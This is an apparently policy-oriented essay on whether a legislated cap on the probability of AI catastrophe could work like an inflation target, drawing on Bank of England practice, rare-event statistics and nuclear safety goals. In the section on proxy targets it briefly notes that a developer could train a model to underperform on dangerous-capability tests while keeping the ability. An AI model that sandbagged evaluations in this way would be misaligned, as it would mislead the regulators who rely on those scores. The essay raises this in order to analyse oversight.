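# Can the probability of an AI catastrophe serve as a regulatory target?

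## How an inflation target works, and what a catastrophe target would need

An inflation target is a numerical goal for how fast consumer prices should rise. The government usually sets or approves the figure, though in some countries the central bank picks it. The central bank then adjusts interest rates to reach the target, and the public can compare the result with an official statistic. Inflation targeting is probably the best-known case of a democracy giving unelected experts a powerful job while still being able to check whether they did it.

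Some researchers and company leaders put a percentage on the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a disaster, anything from an engineered pandemic to human extinction. A parliament could in principle cap that chance, just as a government caps inflation, by ordering an AI regulator to keep it below a stated level and letting the regulator choose the means. This catastrophe target would set a maximum probability, over a stated period, of an AI-caused disaster of a stated size. Whether it could work as an inflation target does, or would turn into a set of substitute measures that experts choose, depends on what makes an inflation target work.

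### The British arrangement

The United Kingdom is a good example because one institution chooses the inflation target and another pursues it. The Bank of England has set interest rates independently since 1997, but the Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once in every 12-month period, according to HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025). In October 2026 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, John Healey, again confirmed a target of 2 per cent a year on the Consumer Prices Index (CPI) (Financial News, *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%*, 2026). The target applies at all times and is symmetric, so inflation of 1 per cent is as much a miss as inflation of 3 per cent.

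The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee then decides how to reach the target. Five of its nine members are senior Bank officials, and the Chancellor appoints the other four from outside. A Treasury representative attends but has no vote. The committee's main instrument, meaning what it changes to reach the target, is Bank Rate, the interest rate that affects loans and savings across the economy. When the committee raises Bank Rate, borrowing costs more, so households and firms spend less, output and employment weaken, and in time prices rise more slowly. The effect on prices can take a long time. The political theorist Jens van ’t Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, cites an American estimate in which a rate rise of one percentage point cuts industrial production by 4.3 per cent over two years, while prices do not move until those two years are up.

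A separate body, the Office for National Statistics, compiles the index and publishes it monthly on dates it announces in advance. On 18 November 2026, it reported CPI inflation of 3.6 per cent for the 12 months to October and scheduled the next release for 16 December (ONS, 2026).

If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor of the Bank of England must write the Chancellor a public letter. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England and the Chancellor* lists what the Governor must explain: why inflation left the target, what the committee is doing about it, when inflation should return to target, what trade-off the committee has made between inflation and output, and how all of this meets the government's objectives. If inflation is still out of range three months later, the Governor writes again.

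### The overshoot of 2021 to 2023

The system has had one severe test. Inflation climbed through 2021 and 2022 to a peak of 11.1 per cent in October 2022 (HM Treasury, 2024), more than five times the target. The committee had raised Bank Rate twice by the time Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and kept raising it until it reached 5.25 per cent in August 2023, after which inflation fell back. The Bank gave this account in evidence to MPs, summarised in Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). By September 2024 inflation was down to 1.7 per cent (Bailey, 2026).

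Anyone could see from the monthly statistics that inflation had missed the target, without relying on the Bank's word. The rules required the Governor to explain the miss, and the committee had a tool to respond with and time to use it.

It is harder to say whose fault it was, and people still argue about it. In *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill (2026), attributes much of the fall in inflation to an unwinding of earlier pressures, so interest rates do not deserve all the credit. Lord Bridges of Headley, as chair of the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, was blunter about the rise. MoneyAge's *‘Reforms are vital’ to BoE performance, Economic Affairs Committee says* quotes him telling the Bank to learn from "the errors it made – along with other central banks". Because the same energy shock hit many countries, outsiders can compare the Bank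 with other central banks to sort error from bad luck. A review by the American economist Ben Bernanke did that for the Bank's forecasts, and found them about as good as those of other central banks and of private forecasters in Britain.

The record also runs for decades. The Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026) reports that CPI inflation has averaged 2.5 per cent since independence, against 7.3 per cent between 1967 and 1997, but has been above target for most of the last five years. It was above target again in the autumn of 2026, and in November the Bank of England raised Bank Rate to 4 per cent (*Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026). With this many readings, people can check predictions about how often inflation will miss the target. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be far enough off target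 to require a letter perhaps 40 to 60 per cent of the time, but ten years went by before a Governor had to write one.

### Setting the goal and choosing the means

Economists distinguish between goal independence, where a central bank chooses its own goals, and instrument independence, where it chooses only how to pursue them. Van ’t Klooster traces these terms to a 1994 paper by Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer. The Bank of England has instrument independence. Bailey (2026) said in a speech, *Central bank independence*, that few independent central banks set their own objectives, but that practice varies on who sets the numerical target.

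The distinction does not fully hold in practice, though. Van 't Klooster's main complaint is that most mandates are so vague that central bankers end up choosing the goal as well. The Bank of Japan must by law aim at "price stability", but it decides what that means. The US Federal Reserve must pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, with no guidance on what to do when these conflict. An official who interprets a vague goal has some goal independence, even if the statute was not meant to grant it, and the same would be true of an AI regulator ordered to keep the public "safe".

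The usual reason given for delegating monetary policy is the time-consistency problem, which Bailey's speech describes briefly. A government wants low inflation and sincerely promises it, and workers and firms agree wages and prices on the strength of that promise. The government then has a reason to break it, because a little surprise inflation would lower unemployment for a while or lighten the public debt. But workers and firms can see this coming, so they build higher inflation into their wages and prices, and the country gets the inflation without any lasting gain in jobs. Delegation makes the promise believable because the people who set the interest rate do not face the next election and their reputations depend on hitting the target.

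The argument also applies fairly well to AI. A government might sincerely promise strict safeguards, then find good reasons to make an exception when a profitable new model is ready for release and a rival country is close behind. Companies that expected the exception would spend little on the safeguards. This is a real argument for making an AI regulator independent of ministers, but it does not show that the regulator's goal should be a probability.

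Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has worked out the conditions for this sort of delegation in most detail. Tucker argues that expertise is not enough to justify it, because experts can simply advise a minister who then decides. There must also be a commitment problem of the kind just described. *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, Money and Banking's commentary on Tucker's book, reprints the full list of conditions. Legislators must be able to specify the goal, and society's preferences about it must be reasonably stable. People must have good grounds to expect the agency's instruments to work, and there must be experts outside the agency who can judge its performance. The agency should not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.

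That last condition matters for a catastrophe target, because deciding how much risk of a million deaths a country should accept in return for the benefits of AI is a major choice of values. The amount of risk of a given harm that a society, or someone acting for it, is willing to accept is usually called a risk tolerance. In Tucker's view, elected politicians should set it, and a catastrophe target is attractive because they would do so openly, with a number.

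In slides for a talk at Columbia University, Tucker (2018) summarizes the main design rule of *Unelected Power*, which is that the legislature should set "a clear objective that can be monitored". Most of Tucker's examples of failure are American. For instance, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", which leaves the agency to decide what is adequate. Tucker is equally critical of what the slides call a "trust us" regime, such as bank supervision, where outsiders can judge the agency's work only after it has failed.

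### Four tests of an operational target

British practice and Tucker's precepts together give four tests. A goal that passes all four is an operational target, meaning that politicians can delegate it and then hold someone accountable for meeting it.

1. Statement: legislators can write the goal down in advance, precisely enough that the regulator does not get to decide what it means.
2. Measurement: someone other than the regulator can measure how things stand against the goal.
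3. Correction: when policy errs, there is time to notice and put it right.
4. Attributable miss: when the regulator misses the goal, outsiders can tell bad policy from bad luck, at least roughly.

The 2 per cent target easily meets the tests of statement and measurement. It also meets the test of correction, though correction is slow because a rate rise takes two years to work. It meets the test of attributable miss well but not perfectly, as the dispute over 2021 to 2023 shows.

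A target can involve judgement and still pass all the tests. Inflation targeting involves a lot of judgement, beginning with the choice of index. A Bank of England staff paper, *Inflation composition and monetary stabilization* (2026), describes every inflation index as "an aggregation rule", meaning one possible way of combining many prices. In October 2026 CPI inflation was 3.6 per cent, the version that includes owner-occupiers' housing costs was 3.7 per cent, and core CPI, which leaves out energy, food, alcohol and tobacco, was 2.8 per cent. The first two are more than one percentage point above the target, a gap that requires the Governor to write a letter of explanation. If the Treasury had chosen core CPI for its target, that month's figure would not have required a letter.

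Someone also has to choose the horizon over which the target must be met. The remit lets the committee tolerate a temporary miss after a shock when the alternative is a needless swing in output, and the committee judges how long "temporary" may last. After the Brexit vote in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank expected inflation to go above target. According to van ’t Klooster, the Bank decided not to raise rates because it expected that doing so would put 250,000 people out of work. He rightly treats this as a political choice by unelected officials.

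Under an inflation target, the Treasury publicly chooses the index in advance, and the monthly figure then comes from price collectors who have no stake in the committee's decisions. The committee uses its judgement to decide how to respond to that figure. With the probability of an AI catastrophe, much of the judgement is needed to produce the figure itself.

### A catastrophe target, written out

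Here is what a legislature might enact:

> The AI regulator shall keep the probability that AI systems cause an event killing more than one million people below 1 in 10,000 in any calendar year.

The form is plausible, since Tucker has suggested that legislators could set the same kind of limit on the expected frequency of a financial crisis like that of 2008 over a stated period. A catastrophe target is much less precise than "2 per cent on the CPI", though it looks nearly as precise, because much depends on terms that a drafter would still have to define.

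If the threshold for a catastrophe is one million deaths, the target treats an event that kills 1.1 million people the same as one that kills everyone. Yet a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing a million people averages out to 100 deaths a year, while the same chance of losing all eight billion averages out to 800,000. A regulator could therefore meet the target while the risk shifted from events near the threshold to extinction. A legislature could address this by setting several limits, with stricter ones for larger harms, but it would then have to defend several numbers. A death count also misses outcomes that kill nobody at first, such as people permanently losing control of AI systems.

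Causation is even harder to define. Suppose a terrorist group uses a chatbot to plan its work and releases an engineered virus, but could have done the same without the chatbot a year later. Did AI cause the deaths? A strict definition would count only events that would not have happened without the AI system. A looser one would count any event to which AI made a serious contribution, which could include a war in which both sides used AI to pick targets. US state AI laws already contain definitions of harm that have to make this kind of distinction. The probability could easily differ by a factor of ten between the two definitions, in which case the choice of definition would matter more than the choice between a target of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 50,000.

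The period is easier to specify, since it is mostly arithmetic. If the yearly probability is *p* and stays constant, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *np* when *np* is small. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year therefore allows about 1 in 1,000 over a decade and about 1 in 100 over a century. Voters might well accept the yearly figure but object to the century figure, although both describe the same policy. A company might also train a dangerous model this year that does its damage three years later, so the drafter has to decide which year's limit the risk counts toward.

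The target must also specify its scope, where careless drafting would do the most damage. The sample sentence reads as a limit for the whole world, but a regulator deals with companies, and companies release models. Suppose the regulator instead applied 1 in 10,000 to each of 20 companies whose risks were independent. The formula is the same with companies in place of years, and the total comes to about 1 in 500 a year. If the limit applied to each model, and each company had five models, the total would be about 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times what the legislature intended. The total would be lower if the risks overlapped, for example because the models shared a flaw. If a world limit of 1 in 10,000 were divided equally among the 20 companies, each would get 1 in 200,000. Somebody would have to divide it and decide what a newcomer gets, which begins to look like the choice about winners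 and losers that Tucker wants to keep away from independent agencies. A national regulator also doesn't control what companies do abroad, so it could miss a world target without making a mistake.

A patient drafter could settle all of this. The result would be long and ugly, but so is tax law. A catastrophe target can therefore probably be stated precisely.

A statistics office measures inflation. Someone also has to produce the probability for the sample target, and if that is the regulator, the goal and the instrument are no longer separate. A regulator that adopts a method giving half the previous estimate doubles the risk it may allow. It would in practice have goal independence, which would be hard to spot because the number Parliament wrote into the statute would stay the same.

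### Disasters that leave a second chance

The sample target also lumps together events that differ in a way that matters a great deal for the third test. An AI-caused disaster that killed a million people would be among the worst in history, but the society it struck would survive. It could hold an inquiry, sack the regulator and tighten the rules, much as the Bank raised interest rates after inflation took off, though the harm there was vastly smaller. Tucker counts "policy via trial and error" among the basic values of a democracy. On that view, a system of government keeps its legitimacy through failures and disasters partly because the public can throw out the people in charge and try something else.

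Extinction and permanent loss of control are one-shot events, meaning events that cannot be repeated or that leave no chance to correct policy afterwards. Extinction leaves nobody to correct it, while permanent loss of control leaves people who, by definition, can no longer switch off or redirect the systems doing the harm. An open letter explaining why the probability of extinction had gone above 1 in 10,000 would be useful only before the event, so regulating one-shot events depends entirely on how good the advance estimate is. With survivable catastrophes, regulators might at least learn from the first one.

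A target for one-shot events can still serve a purpose. A legislature may care far more about extinction than about anything else on the list, and it may want to put its risk tolerance on record. But such a target passes the test of correction only if the regulator can detect a rise in the probability and reverse it before anything goes wrong.

### Proxy targets and Goodhart's law

A natural response is to set a proxy target, an observable quantity that a regulator controls in place of the catastrophe probability. Examples include a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, the amount of computing used to train it, and the number of incidents that companies report in a year. Legislators can specify a proxy target, outsiders can often check it, and a company that breaches it can usually fix the breach within months. A good proxy might pass all four tests if judged only as a goal in itself.

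A proxy works only if it tracks the risk the legislature wanted to limit. Somebody has to claim that keeping the test score below 40, say, keeps the yearly probability of a million deaths below 1 in 10,000. That claim is technical, so experts will make it. If they are wrong, the regulator can hit its proxy every year while the real risk climbs.

Using the proxy as a target can also weaken its link to the danger. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version, about monetary policy, in the 1970s, after seeing statistical relationships between money and the rest of the economy break down when the authorities tried to steer by them. A test score tracks danger reasonably well while nobody has a reason to change the score. Once a licence depends on it, a company can train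 its model to do badly on questions like those in the test without reducing the underlying ability. Developers can meet a limit on training computation by getting the same abilities out of less computation, and companies can meet a limit on reported incidents by reporting fewer. Even if a hundred teams search honestly for ways to get under a limit, some of the ways they find will lower the number without reducing the danger, and those will often be the cheapest.

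The CPI is open to the same pressure. A government that wanted a flattering figure could hold down the prices of a few goods that weigh heavily in the index. It is protected partly because the statisticians work separately from the people judged by it, and partly because households notice when the official figure no longer matches what they pay. Nobody would notice from their own experience if the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so a proxy for that chance could be wrong for years before anyone found out.

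## What observation can show about a rare or unrepeatable disaster

Unlike the price of bread, the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be observed directly. People can observe only whether a catastrophe has happened. The obvious way to check the sample target of 1 in 10,000 a year is therefore to count the years that pass without one, but this would take too many years to be practical.

### Counting quiet years

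Surgeons face a small version of this problem when an operation hasn't killed anyone yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the statistical rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper 95 per cent limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. A surgeon with 100 patients and no deaths can therefore rule out a death rate much above 3 per cent, but can't conclude that the operation is safe.

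The formula also applies to years, if the yearly probability *p* stays constant and one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* years in a row without a disaster is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. If *p* were higher than 3/*n*, a run that long would have less than a 5 per cent chance, so statisticians reject those values.

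Showing in this way that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 quiet years, perhaps six times as long as writing has existed. The four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 are too few for the shortcut, which needs *n* to be above 30, so the limit has to be calculated exactly. Four quiet years rule out only yearly risks above 53 per cent.

A much longer record exists for natural disasters. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. It therefore takes roughly the whole history of the species to support a limit like the one in the sample statute with great confidence. These bounds do not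 cover risks that earlier humans did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare.

### Judging a regulator after five years

Suppose the legislature is less demanding and sets the limit at 0.1 per cent a year, but the regulator does badly and the true risk is 1 per cent. The chance that the regulator's head serves a five-year term without a disaster is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 95 per cent. If the regulator had kept the risk exactly at the limit, the chance would have been 99.5 per cent. Either way, the term will very probably pass without a disaster, and voters will learn almost nothing about whether the regulator met the limit.

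Waiting longer helps, but slowly. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent a year or 0.01 per cent. A year without a disaster is about 1.01 times as likely if the lower figure is right (0.9999/0.99). These factors multiply from year to year, so it takes about 300 such years for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the lower figure, even though the two risks differ a hundredfold.

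A disaster is far more informative than a quiet year, but it doesn't settle whether the regulator met its target. A regulator that holds the annual risk at its 0.1 per cent target still has about a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster in a five-year term, against 4.9 per cent for one that lets the risk reach 1 per cent. A disaster therefore moves the odds towards failure by a factor of about ten. Someone who had good grounds to put the odds at ten to one that the regulator was on target would now think success and failure about equally likely. The regulator could attribute the disaster to bad luck, and it might be right. Outsiders could judge the Bank of England against other central banks, but they have no second world to compare when a regulator limits the risk to the whole world.

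### Testing instead of waiting

Testing a computer system before release can only partly make up for the lack of historical experience, even if a company runs the system millions of times. Engineers working on aircraft software ran into this limit decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that a system have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years, and a single failure would still be a poor basis for an estimate.

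Butler and Finelli also looked at whether engineers could predict a program's failure rate by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program good enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

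*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. Someone who starts with no view about a program, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Even odds on a billion hours would require watching it run without failure for a billion hours. A tester who wants even odds on a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe the program is that reliable before starting. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior beliefs if they have a scientific basis. They examined the likely sources, including good design practice, past success with similar products and mathematical proof, and found that even in combination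 these fell well short of justifying such confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini looked back two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought the basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but people then had to worry about whether they could trust the simulation and the program that marked its results.

AI models are easier to test in bulk than flight computers. Suppose a company runs a million test conversations with a model and none goes badly wrong. By the rule of three, the chance of a bad conversation is at most about 3 in a million. If the public holds a billion conversations a day with the model, that limit still allows about 3,000 bad ones daily. Few if any would lead to a catastrophe, but the test doesn't measure what fraction would. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample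 of the real ones, and this assumption fails for a terrorist who spends months looking for a way around the safeguards.

### When the calculation may be wrong

If neither history nor testing can measure the probability, the regulator will have to calculate it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out a difficulty with all such calculations. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The chance that readers actually care about is

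P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where X means that the catastrophe happens, A that the argument is sound and ¬A that it isn't. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

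The chance that a scientific argument has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In an extreme case, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> in connection with fears that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a dangerous black hole. The collider may well be perfectly safe, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that number.

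Suppose the regulator's model puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, below the sample target's limit of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong. If the risk in that case is 1 in 100, the formula gives an overall risk of about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. If it is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 17,000, which meets the target. Whether the regulator has complied with the law therefore depends on a guess about the risk if its model is wrong.

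Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in an argument for a very low probability is more likely to understate the danger than overstate it, because when an estimate is already close to zero, practically any other value is higher. They think a second, independent argument would help, since it is less likely that both are wrong. A regulator could commission two risk models from separate teams, though teams that have read the same papers and talked to the same experts would be less independent than they seemed.

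### A risk that keeps changing

All these calculations assume a constant yearly probability, or at least a fixed system. Butler and Finelli noted that a changing failure rate would require even more testing, because testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each point in time. A repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so, as Littlewood and Strigini observed, engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program as much as the old one. A new frontier model is a much bigger change than a repair. Deciding how much its predecessor's clean record should count would require a measure of how similar the two models are, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure even for ordinary software.

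*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that an AI system may itself discover new ways to fail, and describes the result as a "time-varying failure surface". By contrast, an engineer assessing a power grid could combine known failure rates for its parts.

Suppose the risk starts at the legal limit of 1 in 10,000 and doubles every year. After seven years there is still a nearly 99 per cent chance that no catastrophe has occurred, but the risk for the eighth year is 1.28 per cent, more than a hundred times the limit. A long record without a catastrophe can give an upper bound on the average risk over the period, but the regulator needs to know the risk for the current year.

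### What survivors can see

Extinction adds a further complication, because nobody would survive to observe it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the historical record understate the risk. Its example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Of 100 planets facing this risk, on average 50 would have no eruption, 45 would have one that killed everyone, and 5 would have one that left survivors. Only 5 of the 55 planets that still had people, or 1 in 11, would have had an eruption. People who took 1 in 11 as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If the eruption always killed everyone, no survivor would ever find one in the record, and the paper concludes that historical estimates would then deserve no confidence. *How Unlikely is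 a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had made a similar point about events that would destroy the Earth. Its estimate, based on the ages of planets instead, is that such events happen at most once per billion years.

The main published criticism is *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024). Thomas accepts that survivors tend to have had fewer dangerous eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But he argues that their long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and that in a long record the two effects cancel. He imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian has no reason to correct for survival, and a human geologist who knows the same facts about eruptions should arrive at the same estimate.

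The argument is hard to reject once both observers share all their evidence, but AI regulators probably don't need to settle the dispute. If Thomas is right, four years of advanced AI without a catastrophe count as ordinary evidence, but so short a record rules out almost nothing. If he is wrong, those years are even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. A disaster that killed a million people would leave billions of witnesses, so the anthropic shadow hardly affects the lower end of the sample target.

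### Probability for an event that happens once

The probability of an AI catastrophe can be meaningful even though we have no series of Earths in which to count catastrophes. Bookmakers quote odds on elections that will happen only once, and people understand them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against launching had imprecise expert judgement rather than large statistical trials, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch.

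This reply lets a probability target pass the test of statement, because a legislature can define 1 in 10,000 as the confidence one would have of drawing a single marked ball from 10,000. It helps much less with the test of measurement, because people start from different beliefs and a few years without a catastrophe barely change those beliefs. Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the yearly risk is 1 per cent rather than 0.01 per cent, and a pessimist thinks there is a 90 per cent chance. After four years without a catastrophe, the optimist should put that chance at 9.6 per cent and the pessimist at 89.6 per cent.

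Supposedly neutral starting assumptions don't settle the probability, because they give different answers. One standard choice treats every possible yearly risk as equally likely beforehand, and after four years without a catastrophe it gives a 1 in 6 chance of one in the next year. Another, equally respectable choice gives 1 in 10. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that only two of the common neutral choices agree with the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* sensibly recommends using all the available information openly instead. Under a catastrophe target, though, experts would have to decide how much weight to give that information, and their past forecasts would be a weak check on their judgment because rare events leave few outcomes to score.

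### Large risks are easier to spot

It is much easier to detect a high risk than to confirm a low one. A yearly risk of 10 per cent has a 41 per cent chance of producing a disaster within five years, and about 30 quiet years would rule it out. Tests have the same asymmetry. Butler and Finelli wrote of experiments on ultra-reliable software that "negative results are possible, but never positive results". A tester who gets working instructions for a dangerous virus from a model has found a danger, but a model that refuses a hundred times may still comply on the next attempt. Correcting an estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed also matters little when the estimate is high. Ord and colleagues give the example of a risk that goes from 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent.

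This means the test of attributable miss still partly works. If the limit is as low as 1 in 10,000 a year, a survivable disaster would be strong evidence against the regulator, because a disaster within a five-year term is about 100 times as likely at a true yearly risk of 1 per cent as at the limit. Someone who had put the odds at nine to one that the regulator was meeting the limit should then put them at about eleven to one that it was not. But this evidence would arrive only after a million deaths, and nobody would be left to use it after extinction. Before a disaster, outsiders could sometimes show that a regulator had ignored an obvious danger, but they could hardly ever show that it had kept the risk below the limit.

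### Watching the steps before a disaster

A catastrophe usually needs several things to go wrong, and people can observe some of them. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic requires a model to give a terrorist real help, the company to miss it, and the terrorist then to make and release the virus. If the first step has a 1 in 20 chance of happening in any year, and each later step has a 1 in 20 chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of all three is 1 in 8,000. Nobody could measure that directly, but an event with a 1 in 20 yearly chance should happen within a few decades, and a regulator that also ran tests and collected reports of failed attempts could learn about it sooner. Nuclear regulators study near misses for this reason.

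This method helps most with the test of correction, since a regulator that sees the early steps becoming common can tighten safeguards before the last one. It also helps with measurement, because outsiders can count incidents. Its weak point is multiplying the probabilities of the steps. A regulator would probably have to estimate the later steps from separate evidence, which may understate them, because a terrorist clever enough to get past the company may also be unusually good in a laboratory. If the later steps always followed the first, the chance of all three would be 1 in 20, which is 400 times higher than the multiplied estimate.

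Software engineers mistakenly assumed that failures would be independent when they hoped to get very reliable systems by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, Littlewood and Strigini suggest, is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places.

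Wisakanto and colleagues also break the route to an AI disaster into steps, but they recommend broad bands for likelihood, such as orders of magnitude, because the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. If the band for the sample target ran from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,000, it would include the limit, so a regulator could not tell whether it had met its target.

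## Nuclear power: a numerical safety goal and the accident record

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the probability of a disaster by breaking it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of those steps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, drew on the results to adopt numerical safety goals in 1986, and it still uses them. These goals are among the closest things any government has to a target for the probability of a catastrophe.

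The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety and let the regulator decide what was adequate. For two decades the regulator did so without estimating probabilities. It assumed certain bad accidents would happen, added generous safety margins and required several layers of protection. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating the risk of an ordinary power reactor until the Reactor Safety Study came out in October 1975.

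### Fault trees and event trees

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. The disaster the study analysed was a core melt. A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, enough to melt the core unless water keeps flowing over it, so most routes to a melt involve a loss of cooling.

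An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Here is a small example with invented numbers.

Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 50 years. Two diesel generators then have to power the cooling pumps, and if both fail, a steam-driven pump has to cool the core alone. That sequence is the event tree. The fault tree for the diesels has an AND gate, because the plant loses backup power only if both fail. If each fails one time in 50, independently, both fail one time in 2,500. The tree also needs an OR gate, because contaminated fuel could stop both at once. If that happens 6 times in 10,000, the chance of losing both diesels rises to 1 in 1,000. If the steam-driven pump fails one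 time in 20, the yearly chance of core damage by this route is

1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/1,000,000

A full study adds up the frequencies of many such routes to get the plant's core damage frequency, which engineers state per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). An analyst who forgot about the contaminated fuel would have put this route at 1 in 2.5 million, and nothing in the arithmetic would have revealed the mistake.

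The Reactor Safety Study's own total was about 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

### From a health goal to a diesel generator

In March 1979 about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Less than two months later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended numerical safety goals. The committee drafted a trial set in 1980 and described the choice of limits as mainly a social and political task. The NRC then held two workshops, took public comments and tested a version for two years. Its commissioners, whom the president appoints, settled the final text in August 1986.

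The main goal is for people to bear "no significant additional risk" from living near a nuclear plant. The commissioners quantified this in two ways. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Many industry commenters had wanted 1 per cent.

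Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed for advanced reactors translates the health objectives into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer death. These risks are too small to check by counting deaths. If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, about 200 die of cancer each year from other causes, and the objective allows the plant to add one death every five years. Chance alone can easily change the yearly total by 15 or more. For this reason, Stein (2022) argued in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* that the health objectives don't work as a measure of performance.

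The NRC therefore uses two substitutes that describe failures of the plant itself: a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000. A large early release is roughly one that escapes the containment building before people nearby can evacuate. The second figure matches the goal for prompt deaths if the average person within a mile has a 1 in 20 chance of dying in such a release, since 1/100,000 × 1/20 is 5 in 10 million. Experts have to estimate that chance using models of radiation, weather and evacuation. White notes in *Risk Metrics* that these substitutes rest on significant assumptions, many of which are conservative.

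Plant owners then need equipment and procedures that keep the calculated frequencies low, such as diesel generators and a schedule for testing them. Different people decided each step, and the legal force of their decisions varies considerably.

| Step | Limit | Who decided | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate protection | No number | Congress, 1954 | Statute |
| Added risk to neighbours | 0.1 per cent of comparable risks | NRC commissioners, 1986 | Policy statement |
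| Core damage frequency | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Advisers proposed it in 1980; commissioners endorsed it as a benchmark in 1990 | Guidance |
| Large early release frequency | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | NRC staff proposed it in 1997; commissioners approved the draft guide | Guidance |
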